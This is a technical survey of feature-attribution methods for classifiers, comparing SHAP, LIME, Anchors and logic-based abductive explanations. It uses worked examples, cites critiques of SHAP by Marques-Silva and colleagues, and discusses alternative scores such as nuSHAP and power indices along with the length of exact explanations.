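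TreeSHAP also works for boosted trees, because a feature's score for a sum of trees is the sum of its scores for each tree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which uses the branch shares described above, from the interventional version, which uses a separate background dataset.

The path-dependent version computes exact Shapley values for its own game, but that game depends on how the tree is arranged. Suppose a tree predicts 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, both features are 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in another 40%, and each of the other two combinations makes up 10%. If the tree tests x₁ first, the scores for the instance (1, 1) are 0.45 for feature 1 and 0.15 for feature 2. If it tests x₂ first, the scores swap, although both trees classify every input identically and the data are symmetric in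 the two features. The interventional version gives each feature 0.3 for either tree.

**When exact scores are hard to compute.** An explainer can quickly compute SHAP scores for a linear classifier's weighted sum, but not always for its class. The scores for the class add up to the instance's class minus the average class, so we can use them to work out how many inputs get class 1. In Example L, the scores total 0.75, so a quarter of the 32 inputs get class 1. Counting these inputs is hard for linear classifiers in general, so computing the scores exactly must be hard too. Trees don't have this problem, and TreeSHAP works the same way whether the leaves hold classes of 0 and 1 or other numbers.

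*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) points to the same difficulty in weighted voting games, where a group of voters wins if their combined weight reaches a quota. Computing Shapley values for these games is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. When SHAP is applied to a linear classifier's class, the underlying game is exactly such a voting game if all the weights are positive, every feature of the instance is 1, and the background is the all-zeros input. Létoffé and colleagues note that practical algorithms exist for moderate whole-number weights, which work by building up the possible totals step by step.

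### SHAP estimates from samples

If the classifier is a black box or has no efficient exact method, SHAP estimates the scores. The permutation method draws random orders of the features, fixes the features one at a time in each order, and averages the change in output for each feature.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. If the output lies between 0 and 1, each change lies between −1 and 1, so with N independent orders

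> the probability that a score is off by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−Nε²/2).

Sampling about 3,000 feature orders makes it 95% certain that one score is within 0.05 of its exact value, and getting within 0.01 takes about 74,000. The exact value depends on the chosen background. If the program draws every free value from 40 stored rows, sampling more orders brings the estimate closer to the exact score for those 40 rows, which may not represent the population well.

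KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear model as LIME does. They worked out which weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of the m features has the weight

> (m − 1) / ((number of sets of size s) × s × (m − s)).

With five features, the weight is 1/5 for copies that keep one or four features and 1/15 for those that keep two or three. So a copy that keeps almost nothing of the instance counts as much as one that keeps almost everything, whereas LIME would give the second more weight. The weight is infinite for keeping none or all of the features, which forces the scores to add up correctly. If the program tries every set of features, the result is exact for the chosen background. It samples only when there are too many sets to try. *An unexpected unity* found this kind of regression much more accurate than the permutation method for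 two decision trees.

Patel measured how much the feature rankings vary between runs on the same prediction. The median correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. KernelSHAP's higher correlation may come partly from using more classifier outputs per explanation. It used about 60,000 (1,500 feature sets with 40 background rows each), while LIME used 5,000.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each, with the same nominal sample size, on 50 instances from each of four datasets. They counted how many of the top features had scores that were clearly separated across the runs. SHAP generally did better. For a random forest on heart disease data, SHAP's ranking was at least as reliable as LIME's for 74% of the instances, and LIME's was at least as reliable as SHAP's for 36%. On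 two other datasets, SHAP gave almost identical scores every time, probably because the sample covered most or all of the possible sets of features, of which there are only 256 when a dataset has eight features.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of unstable explanations in which changing the random seed changes which features a SHAP estimate ranks as important. This can happen with KernelSHAP or the permutation method, but not with TreeSHAP or the formula for linear models, which always return the same scores for the same model, instance and background.

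### What the scores guarantee

Exact SHAP scores have four properties, often called the Shapley axioms:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output for the instance and the average output.
- Two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- The scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

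No other way of dividing up the output has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list, which includes consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation, that feature's score does not fall. But these properties hold relative to the game, which defines what a set of features is worth. Létoffé and colleagues stress that a different definition leads to different Shapley values, and that the axioms don't determine which definition to use.

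KernelSHAP's estimates also add up to the correct total, but the method forces them to, so this is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Any errors in the scores cancel out in the sum. In Patel's experiment, the totals were correct to about 16 decimal places in all 3,240 explanations.

LIME's scores need not add up to any particular value. In Example T, with equal weights, its linear model gives the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) an output of 1.19, although the tree's output is 1. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the sample grows. These values are proportional to the model's weights if the model is linear, and they are zero for features that any model ignores. The proof also gives a sample size that guarantees a given accuracy, but it is far larger than necessary. For ten features, four bins and an output between 0 and 1, it requires more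 than 10²⁰ copies to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability. In their experiments, 5,000 copies already gave coefficients close to the predicted values on average.

LIME also aims for local fidelity, meaning that its linear model should behave like the classifier near the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear model may not exist, and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows theoretically that some error generally remains even when the explained model is itself linear, because LIME replaces numbers with bins. In Patel's experiment, LIME's linear models typically accounted for 54.5% of the weighted variation in the forest's output, and for less than half of it in a fifth of the explanations. With LIME's default bins turned on, the typical figure rose to about 62%.

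None of these properties implies that a set of features guarantees the prediction. In Example T, features 1 and 2 have a total SHAP score of 9/32, and so do features 1 and 3. Fixing the first pair guarantees class 1, but with the second pair fixed, the class becomes 0 if x₂ and x₄ are both 0. No rule based only on the scores could tell the two pairs apart. Patel also cites evidence that someone who controls a biased model can make its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

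### Anchors: rules with an estimated precision

Anchors, a method from LIME's developers, produces a rule such as "if x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, then class 1", which looks much like a formal explanation. The rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that the classifier assigns to the same class as the instance being explained.

The program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of the instance's feature values as a condition. To estimate each candidate's precision, it runs the classifier on random inputs that meet the candidate's conditions. It extends the most promising candidates until one has a precision above a chosen target, often 95%, with high probability. If several rules pass, it picks the one with the highest coverage, the share of inputs the rule applies to.

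In Example L, with all inputs equally likely, the rule for feature 1 has a precision of 1/2. Adding feature 3 raises it to 7/8, and adding feature 4 as well raises it to 1. With a target of 95%, Anchors should arrive at {1, 3, 4}, which is also the abductive explanation. With a target of 85%, it should stop at {1, 3}. This rule is shorter and covers a quarter of all inputs instead of an eighth, but it has an exception.

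The program can only estimate the precision, which depends on the distribution from which it draws its inputs. Ten random inputs that meet the conditions of {1, 3} will all be in class 1 about 26% of the time, so a small sample could make this rule look perfect. Larger samples make such mistakes less likely but can still miss rare exceptions. If a rule fails for one in a million of the inputs it covers, a random sample of 10,000 of these inputs will contain no counterexample 99% of the time.

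## Testing attribution scores against exact explanations

For a small classifier, a program can compute both the exact SHAP scores and all the abductive explanations of a prediction. These results have no sampling error, so any disagreement between the scores and the explanations comes from their definitions.

### Exact scores for Example T

The table covers three instances of Example T, with all 16 inputs equally likely. The scores are in units of 1/192.

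| Instance | Class | SHAP scores for features 1 to 4 | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 27, 27, 27, 27 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 13, −27, 61, 61 | {3, 4} |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 21, −67, −19, −19 | {2, 3} and {2, 4} |

For (1, 1, 1, 1), all four features have the same score, 27/192 (9/64), so the scores don't show that the features work in pairs. The scores would not change if the classifier instead computed "(x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₄)", although the abductive explanations would then be {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

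For (1, 0, 1, 1), features 1 and 2 have nonzero scores, although neither is relevant. Feature 1 gets its score from the orders in which it is fixed early, when x₂ could still be 1. Fixing x₁ changes nothing once x₂ has been fixed to 0, or once x₃ and x₄ have both been fixed to 1. Feature 2 has a negative score because x₂ = 0 rules out one of the two ways to reach class 1. Features 3 and 4 have by far the largest scores, so a reader who picked the top two would find the abductive explanation.

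For (1, 0, 0, 0), the class is 0, so negative scores count towards the prediction. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but its score is larger in absolute value than those of the relevant features 3 and 4. SHAP's standard charts sort features by absolute value, so they would list feature 1 second. A chart sorted from the most negative score to the most positive would list it last.

In a linear classifier, the order of the scores is more reliable. Suppose that the features are binary, both values are equally common and SHAP explains the weighted sum. For an instance in class 1, the scores then rank the features by drop, as in Example L. By the exchange argument, an irrelevant feature always has a smaller drop than a relevant one, so every relevant feature scores higher than every irrelevant one. This may not hold when features are sorted by absolute score. A feature with weight −10 and value 1 scores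 −5, which may be the largest absolute score, but the feature is already at its worst value and so never appears in an abductive explanation.

### A relevant feature that scores zero

Létoffé and colleagues give another example, a regression tree with two binary features. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. For the instance (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee this output, but fixing x₂ = 1 is not, so x₁ is the only relevant feature. Yet if the four inputs are equally likely, x₁ has a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ has a score of 0.25.

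| Fixed features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average by 0.25, so its score is 0. Fixing feature 2 first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it after feature 1 changes nothing, so its score is 0.25.

This tree belongs to a family whose outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. In each of these trees, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores α. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) presents this as a case of "arbitrary mistakes", since α can be chosen freely. However, the outputs must grow in magnitude with α. For feature 2 to score 100, the tree has to predict −599 and 201 when x₁ = 0, so feature 2 changes the prediction for those inputs by 800.

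Létoffé and colleagues also use models whose features and outputs are real numbers, which addresses a possible objection that real models don't jump between three values. To define relevance for these models, they count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a small tolerance. In their first example, both features range from −0.5 to 1.5. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below 0.5 and x₂ + 1 if it isn't. For (1, 1), feature 1 is again the only relevant feature, but its score is 0 and feature 2's is 0.5.

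That model still jumps at 0.5, so the paper adds a Lipschitz-continuous one, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. This model also outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is, and feature 1 again scores 0. Feature 2 scores 0.25 with the parameter value chosen in the paper. (The paper gives the same averages as for the model that jumps, which would make the score 0.5, but those averages are for a different parameter value.) A Lipschitz-continuous model can therefore have the same problem as a tree.

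### The argument from relevance

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), a preliminary version of a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses such cases to make a general argument against SHAP. An irrelevant feature appears in no abductive explanation, so it is never needed to guarantee the prediction. It also appears in no contrastive explanation, so it never needs to change to get a different prediction. A measure of importance should therefore give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features a nonzero score. SHAP scores break both rules, even when they are exact. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that people who rely on these scores will look at the wrong features.

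Their main example is a tree over four binary features that predicts class 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For (0, 0, 0, 0), the class is 0 and the only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4}. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, but its attribution score of 0.172 is the largest in absolute value. The other three features each have a score of −0.120.

To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 16 inputs of each of the 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. They report the share of functions with at least one affected input. The last column of the table follows from their counts. All score comparisons use absolute values.

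| Problem | Functions affected | Instances affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages for functions look worse because a function is counted if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in 105,184 instances, but only 11,776 instances have such a pair with scores of the same sign. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the difference in sign as a defence of the scores, since feature 1 in their example helps neither to keep the class nor to change it.

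*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can have larger scores than relevant ones for any number of variables, not just four. How often this happens depends on the classifier. For the parity5+5 dataset, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

A list of all possible functions is a poor guide to the classifiers people use, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, turned to two published decision trees, a medical tree with nine features and a textbook tree that separates ripe fruit from unripe. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible inputs (20%) for the medical tree and in 82 of 486 (17%) for the textbook tree. For decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the same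 happened in 11.5% to 33% of tested instances, depending on the dataset.

The medical tree classifies one patient who is over five years old and has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The prediction has two abductive explanations. One consists of age and vomiting, and the other of age and the zone where the patient lives. Age has an attribution score of 0.357, and vomiting and zone each score 0.045. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant because it appears in neither explanation, but it scores −0.143.

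### What the scores measure instead

A defender of SHAP can accept all these calculations and still reject the conclusion. SHAP explains why an output is higher or lower than average, while an abductive explanation identifies what guarantees that output, so a feature can matter for one and not for the other.

In the tree that gives class 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one other feature is 1, learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because an input with x₁ = 1 can never be in class 1. The positive score of feature 1 correctly reflects this push towards class 1, which the other three features outweigh. In the medical example, the negative score indicates that the absence of petechiae counted against the predicted class. A doctor may well want to know that, even though other findings settled the prediction.

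An irrelevant feature can also affect how robust a prediction is. In Example T, the instance (1, 0, 1, 1) is no longer in class 1 if either x₃ or x₄ changes. If x₂ were 1, no single change could flip the class. The negative score for x₂ = 0 reflects this weakness, but the only abductive explanation, {3, 4}, omits x₂.

The examples don't violate the Shapley axioms either. The axiom about zero scores applies to a feature that makes no difference when added to any set of fixed features, such as one the classifier ignores. A feature that is irrelevant in the sense used here may greatly affect the classifier's output on other inputs, and in all these examples it does.

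But the defence doesn't cover everything that supporters of Shapley values have claimed. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied these values to classifiers before SHAP existed, wrote that the axioms ensure that "any effect the features might have" on the output shows up in the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang are right that their counterexamples refute this. In the two-feature regression tree, feature 1 has two opposite effects on the average, which cancel to give a score of zero. A zero score therefore doesn't mean that a feature has no effect.

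Some of the examples also depend on treating class labels as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues use a tree with the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, in which x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1. For one instance in class 1, the only relevant feature scores 0 and two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5. Marques-Silva shows in a talk that renaming classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 raises the relevant feature's score from 0 to 0.278, but neither the original scores nor the new one is meaningful if the classes are only names.

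A user can avoid this by applying SHAP to a different output, which is 1 if the class is the same as the instance's and 0 if it isn't. In the tree with four classes, feature 1 then scores 0.5 and the other two score zero. The same change corrects the scores for the two-feature regression tree, where feature 1 again scores 0.5 and feature 2 scores zero. Marques-Silva calls this "an initial compromise", because the problems with two-class classifiers remain. In Example T, SHAP already explains an output of this kind when the class is 1, so the scores for (1, 0, 1, 1) stay the same.

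The dispute depends on whether a feature should have no importance if no feature selection method can pick it. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) calls this premise evident, but someone who wants to explain shifts from the average has no reason to accept it. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that the two methods measure different things. They reply that a decisive feature can score zero while a useless one gets the largest score, and that they cannot see how such scores could avoid misleading people. This reply works only if "decisive" and "useless" refer to keeping or flipping the class, which is the premise in question.

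They also prove that an irrelevant feature never appears in a minimal adversarial example, where the distance between two inputs is the number of features that differ. This result isn't independent support, because with that distance, the features that change in a minimal adversarial example are a contrastive explanation.

Létoffé and colleagues call attribution scores "misleading" if an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant feature gets a score of zero. They prove that scores can be misleading in this sense, but only experiments with people can show whether the scores lead them to make worse decisions.

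In a 2025 defence of SHAP, He and Shaposhnik acknowledge that studies have found limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and answer that popularity can't establish rigour. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had argued that repairing the mathematical problems requires further assumptions, for example about causes, and that the scores don't suit what people want from an explanation.

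On balance, the counterexamples are a good reason not to use SHAP scores to identify which features determined a prediction, but they give no reason to reject the scores as a description of how an output differs from the average.

### Checking heuristic explanations

An exact explainer can also check the output of other tools on larger models. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* did this in 2019 for boosted trees. It treated the features picked by tools such as LIME and Anchors as a candidate explanation and applied up to three operations:

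- **Validating** means asking a solver for a counterexample.
- **Repairing** means adding features until no counterexample remains.
- **Refining** means removing features that the guarantee doesn't need.

Suppose Anchors returns {1, 3} for Example L. The solver finds the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and adding feature 4 repairs the explanation. If a tool returned {1, 3, 4, 5} instead, the explanation would pass validation, and refining it would remove feature 5.

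A repair can also replace some of the features originally selected. In Example T, the SHAP scores for (1, 1, 1, 1) are tied, so a program that selects the top two might pick features 1 and 3. One way to repair this choice is to fix all four features and then try to free them one at a time, starting with those the program did not select. Feature 2 can be freed, but feature 4 must stay fixed. Feature 1 can then be freed too, which leaves {3, 4}.

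For most of the datasets in the 2019 paper, the heuristic explanations of the vast majority of instances were inadequate when the solver checked them against every possible input. This test is strict because an explanation fails if there is a single counterexample, even one that resembles no real person, and neither LIME nor Anchors guarantees that no counterexample exists. The result shows that people shouldn't read such explanations as guarantees, but not how often the explanations would be wrong for real inputs.

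In 2020, Marques-Silva and colleagues tried a more lenient comparison on naive Bayes classifiers for two datasets, Adult (incomes) and Spambase (emails). They listed all the abductive explanations of an instance and counted how often each feature appeared. For an Anchors rule with three features, for example, they checked how many were among the three most common. For SHAP, they compared the five features with the largest scores to the five most common. They left out instances for which the program couldn't finish the list.

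Both tools usually picked common features. Marques-Silva and colleagues described the correlation as strong but gave the percentages only in a chart. Some overlap is expected by chance on Adult, which usually has 14 features, because two random sets of five would share almost two on average. For more than 2,000 instances, the Anchors rule contained none of the most common features, which the researchers took as a hint that the rule might be less trustworthy.

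That inference is weak, because a good explanation can consist of uncommon features. Take a linear classifier with twelve binary features, a threshold of 11 and weights of 11, 10 and ten times 1. If every feature of the instance is 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the class, as does feature 2 together with any one of the ten features with weight 1. Of these eleven abductive explanations, ten contain feature 2 and only one contains feature 1. The rule "if x₁ = 1, then class 1" is correct and as short as possible, but it would count as a complete miss.

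### Shapley values for a game about guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues don't blame Shapley values themselves for the problems with SHAP. They blame the game, in which a set of features is worth the expected output. Their replacement, which *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) also proposes, is simpler:

> v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

If a program fixes the features one after another, exactly one feature in each order completes the guarantee. A feature's new score is the share of all orders in which that feature completes it. A relevant feature does so in at least one order and scores more than zero, while an irrelevant feature never does and scores zero. The scores always add up to 1, and renaming the classes doesn't change them.

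| Instance | SHAP scores | Scores in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Example T, (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9/64 each | 1/4 each |
| Example T, (1, 0, 1, 1) | 13/192, −27/192, 61/192, 61/192 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Example T, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 21/192, −67/192, −19/192, −19/192 | 0, 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Example L (weighted sum) | 2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1, −0.5 | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Two-feature regression tree, (1, 1) | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

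The new scores no longer conflict with relevance, but they lose other information. In Example L, they no longer show that feature 1 affects the sum much more than feature 4 does. This difference in effect size is also lost whenever a prediction has only one abductive explanation, because each of the k features in that explanation then scores 1/k. The new scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction.

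The new game does not account for near-guarantees either. In Example L, {1, 3} has only one counterexample but is worth 0, the same as the empty set. In a larger model, a set that fails for one input in a million is also worth 0, so one rare input can change all the scores.

The new scores are harder to compute exactly, and Létoffé and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for them. For a linear classifier, the game is a weighted voting game in which the drops are the votes, so exact scores are practical only in special cases, such as when the drops are moderate whole numbers. TreeSHAP has no counterpart for the new game.

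A program can instead estimate the scores from random orders of the features. For linear classifiers and trees, it can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient. A sufficient set stays sufficient as it grows, so binary search can find the feature in each order that makes the set sufficient, using about ten checks for 1,000 features. Sampling never gives an irrelevant feature a score above zero, but it may miss a relevant feature that very rarely makes a set sufficient.

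### Comparing SHAP with nuSHAP

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the new scores. It draws enough random orders to bring an estimate within 0.0015 of the exact value with 98.5% probability. To save time, it checks sufficiency against a table of inputs and outputs instead of the model itself.

One experiment compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, using 50 instances from each, or 20 for images of handwritten digits. It recorded every input on which SHAP ran the model and gave nuSHAP the same inputs, so that both programs had the same information. It then ranked the features by each program's scores and measured how similar the two rankings were.

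The paper's measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top feature in two rankings, then the top two, and so on up to the top five. At each step, it takes the share of features that both lists contain. With the paper's settings, the five steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. These add up to 0.97, so even identical rankings can't score 1. For the iris dataset, which has only four features, the maximum is 0.94.

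The table gives their results for linear models (logistic regression) and decision trees. For comparison, it also gives the average for random rankings and the highest possible value, both of which follow from the weights.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Linear | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Corral | Linear | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
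| Iris | Tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Mux6 | Tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The 2025 paper and the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues both summarise the results as "essentially no correlation", but the figures for these four datasets don't support this. The mean is much closer to the maximum than to the random level for both trees. Agreement is weaker for the two linear models but still clearly better than chance.

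The 2025 paper also calls it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1, although the chosen settings make an overlap of 1 impossible. The highest values for the trees, 0.94 on iris and 0.97 on mux6, are exactly the maximum possible with those settings. The two programs therefore agreed on every position the measure counts for at least one instance in each of these datasets.

The summary fits some of the other models better. For the digit images, which a neural network classified, the mean overlap was 0.00. For the six datasets with nearest-neighbour classifiers or boosted trees, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.41. Agreement on these six is mostly poor but above chance, since they have between 42 and 180 features and random rankings would average 0.04 or less.

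Low overlap with nuSHAP doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP's scores are wrong, because nuSHAP's own scores can be inaccurate when its table omits many possible inputs. For corral and mux6, the table contained nearly all 64 possible inputs, so the check for sufficiency was almost exact. For the digit images, it contained about 2,900 inputs with 784 pixels each, too few to include a counterexample for many insufficient sets of pixels. In the 2025 paper, nuSHAP is "guaranteed" not to mislead, but this guarantee applies to the table, not to the model as a whole. Ties also complicate the comparison, because all irrelevant features score zero in nuSHAP and their order in the ranking is therefore arbitrary.

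In July 2026, Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype.

### Counting abductive explanations

Scores can also come directly from the list of abductive explanations. Formal feature attribution, developed by Yu, Ignatiev, Stuckey and others, scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Biradar and colleagues (2024) instead use power indices, which political scientists developed to measure voters' influence. One of them, the Deegan–Packel index, gives each explanation an equal share of the credit and divides that share equally among its features, so a long explanation contributes less to each of its features than a short one does.

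The example of the student from the first section shows how much the choice of rule matters. The student's admission has three abductive explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades.

| Rule | Work experience | Grades | First application | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
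| Deegan–Packel index | 5/18 | 5/18 | 4/18 | 4/18 |
| Shapley values of the new game | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The features are tied under the first rule. Work experience and grades score slightly higher than the others under the second rule and twice as high under the third. All three rules are consistent with relevance, so relevance alone can't decide between them. Users of these scores have to choose a rule, just as SHAP users have to choose a background distribution.

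Counting explanations can also favour a feature merely because it has many interchangeable partners. In the linear classifier with twelve features, feature 1 guarantees the class alone but appears in only one of the eleven explanations, so its share is 1/11, compared with 10/11 for feature 2. The Deegan–Packel index also favours feature 2, by 5/11 to 1/11. In the game about guarantees, however, feature 1 scores 0.51 and feature 2 scores 0.42. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé object more generally that measures other than Shapley values can also give unsatisfactory results.

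The main drawback of counting is that it requires the whole list of explanations, which can be extremely long even for a small tree. Yu and colleagues therefore developed an "anytime" version, which a user can stop early for an approximate answer. Computing the Shapley values of the new game doesn't require the list, because the program only has to check whether sets of features are sufficient.

Like SHAP, all three rules give the four features of Example T equal scores for (1, 1, 1, 1), so none of them reveals the pairs.

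## When an abductive explanation has too many features

Researchers who compute abductive explanations are among the strongest critics of their length. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) names scalability and explanation size as the most significant drawbacks of the logic-based approach. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls size "one of the most visible limitations" of formal methods. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) says that sufficient sets are "usually too big in practice".

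Abductive explanations can be long partly because their guarantee must hold for every possible input, so a single unusual combination of values can force another feature into the explanation. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), critics often find this condition too strict. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a hypothetical loan applicant whose explanation needs six conditions to guarantee approval, including citizenship and the age of the account. Of the applicants who meet the two conditions on income and debt-to-income ratio, 98% are approved.

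### Where the limit of seven comes from

Several of these papers cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article, "The magical number seven, plus or minus two". Izza and colleagues take it to mean that people can handle seven features, give or take two. Subercaseaux and colleagues write that, according to Miller, explanations with more than nine features are probably too large. But Miller's limit of seven concerns short-term memory, as Koriche and colleagues correctly say, and he did not study explanations of classifiers.

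Someone reading a written explanation can check its conditions one by one without remembering them all. Also, Miller counted chunks, each of which can contain several smaller pieces. A doctor may think of five typical symptoms of one disease as one chunk.

Koriche and colleagues also cite research that puts the limit at four or five variables when people must consider them in relation to each other. This limit is more relevant, but an abductive explanation is a plain list of conditions, so a reader can check whether an applicant meets them without knowing how they interact. Understanding why the conditions are enough may take more effort. Finding the limit for these explanations would require experiments in which people use them.

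### How long exact explanations are

The table gives average lengths on public datasets. The figures for linear classifiers come from Fernandes and Rocha, those for boosted trees from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, and the rest from Izza and colleagues.

| Classifier | Data | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Five datasets | 4.2 (diabetes) to 253 (digits) |
| Naive Bayes | Ten datasets | 4.2 to 12.2 |
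| Decision trees | Seven datasets | 4.4 to 8.2 |
| Decision graphs | Six datasets | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| Boosted trees | 3,755 predictions | 9 |

The objection is strongest for linear classifiers with many features. If the weights are of similar size, no small group of features can outweigh the rest, so the explanation must fix a large share of the features. Wide feature ranges make the problem worse. For the sonar data, explanations contained an average of 42.3 of the 60 features, though this average comes from only about 18 cases.

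An explanation for a decision tree never needs more features than the path contains, so it stays short even when the dataset has many features. On the same spam data with 57 features, explanations averaged 28.2 features for the linear classifier and 7.4 for the tree. This comparison is imperfect because the linear classifier would have classified only 62% of the emails correctly if it had been forced to decide every case.

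Averages also obscure the longest explanations, which reached 14 features in the tree experiments. A short explanation can still include almost every feature, as with a decision graph trained on lending data, where explanations averaged 8.0 of the 9 features.

### One feature instead of 251

Subercaseaux and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which guaranteeing the class requires fixing many features. It has 1,000 binary features, weights of (1000, 1, 1, …, 1) and a threshold of 1,250. Every feature of the instance being explained is 1, so the weighted sum is 1,999 and the class is 1.

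Each feature's drop equals its weight, and the worst-case sum is 0, so the drops of the fixed features must total at least 1,250. The drops of features 2 to 1,000 total only 999, so every sufficient set must include feature 1. It must also include at least 250 of the other features. Any 250 are enough, so every abductive explanation has exactly 251 features.

Now suppose that only feature 1 is fixed, and a coin toss decides each of the others. The class stays 1 if at least 250 of the 999 coins land on heads. The expected number is about 500 and the standard deviation about 16, so fewer than 250 heads would be almost 16 standard deviations below average. The paper puts the probability that the class stays the same at 0.999999 or more. That figure is very cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a change to less than 10⁻⁵⁴. The other 250 features in the explanation are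 needed only for inputs that coin tosses would practically never produce.

The list of 251 features also does not show that one of them matters far more than the rest. SHAP does show this, because for the weighted sum, with both values of every feature equally common, it gives feature 1 a score of 500 and each of the others a score of 0.5.

But SHAP explanations can also be too long. Koriche and colleagues point out that SHAP gives every feature a score, and that if a chart shows only the largest scores, they no longer add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. In this example, the 999 small scores total 499.5, almost as much as feature 1's score.

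### Allowing some exceptions

A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set S of features that preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability δ:

> the probability that κ(x) = κ(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, is at least δ.

It is also called a "δ-relevant set" or "δ-sufficient reason". Most researchers assume that the free features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. The probability is then the share of inputs matching the instance on S that get the same class as the instance. If δ is 1, the definition is that of a sufficient set.

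For Example L, the probabilities are as follows.

| Fixed features | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3/8 |
| 1 and 4 | 5/8 |
| 1 and 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 |

With δ = 0.85, the smallest probabilistic explanation is {1, 3}, which has one feature fewer than the exact explanation. With δ = 0.9, the probabilistic explanation is no shorter than the exact one, because only sets containing features 1, 3 and 4 reach that threshold.

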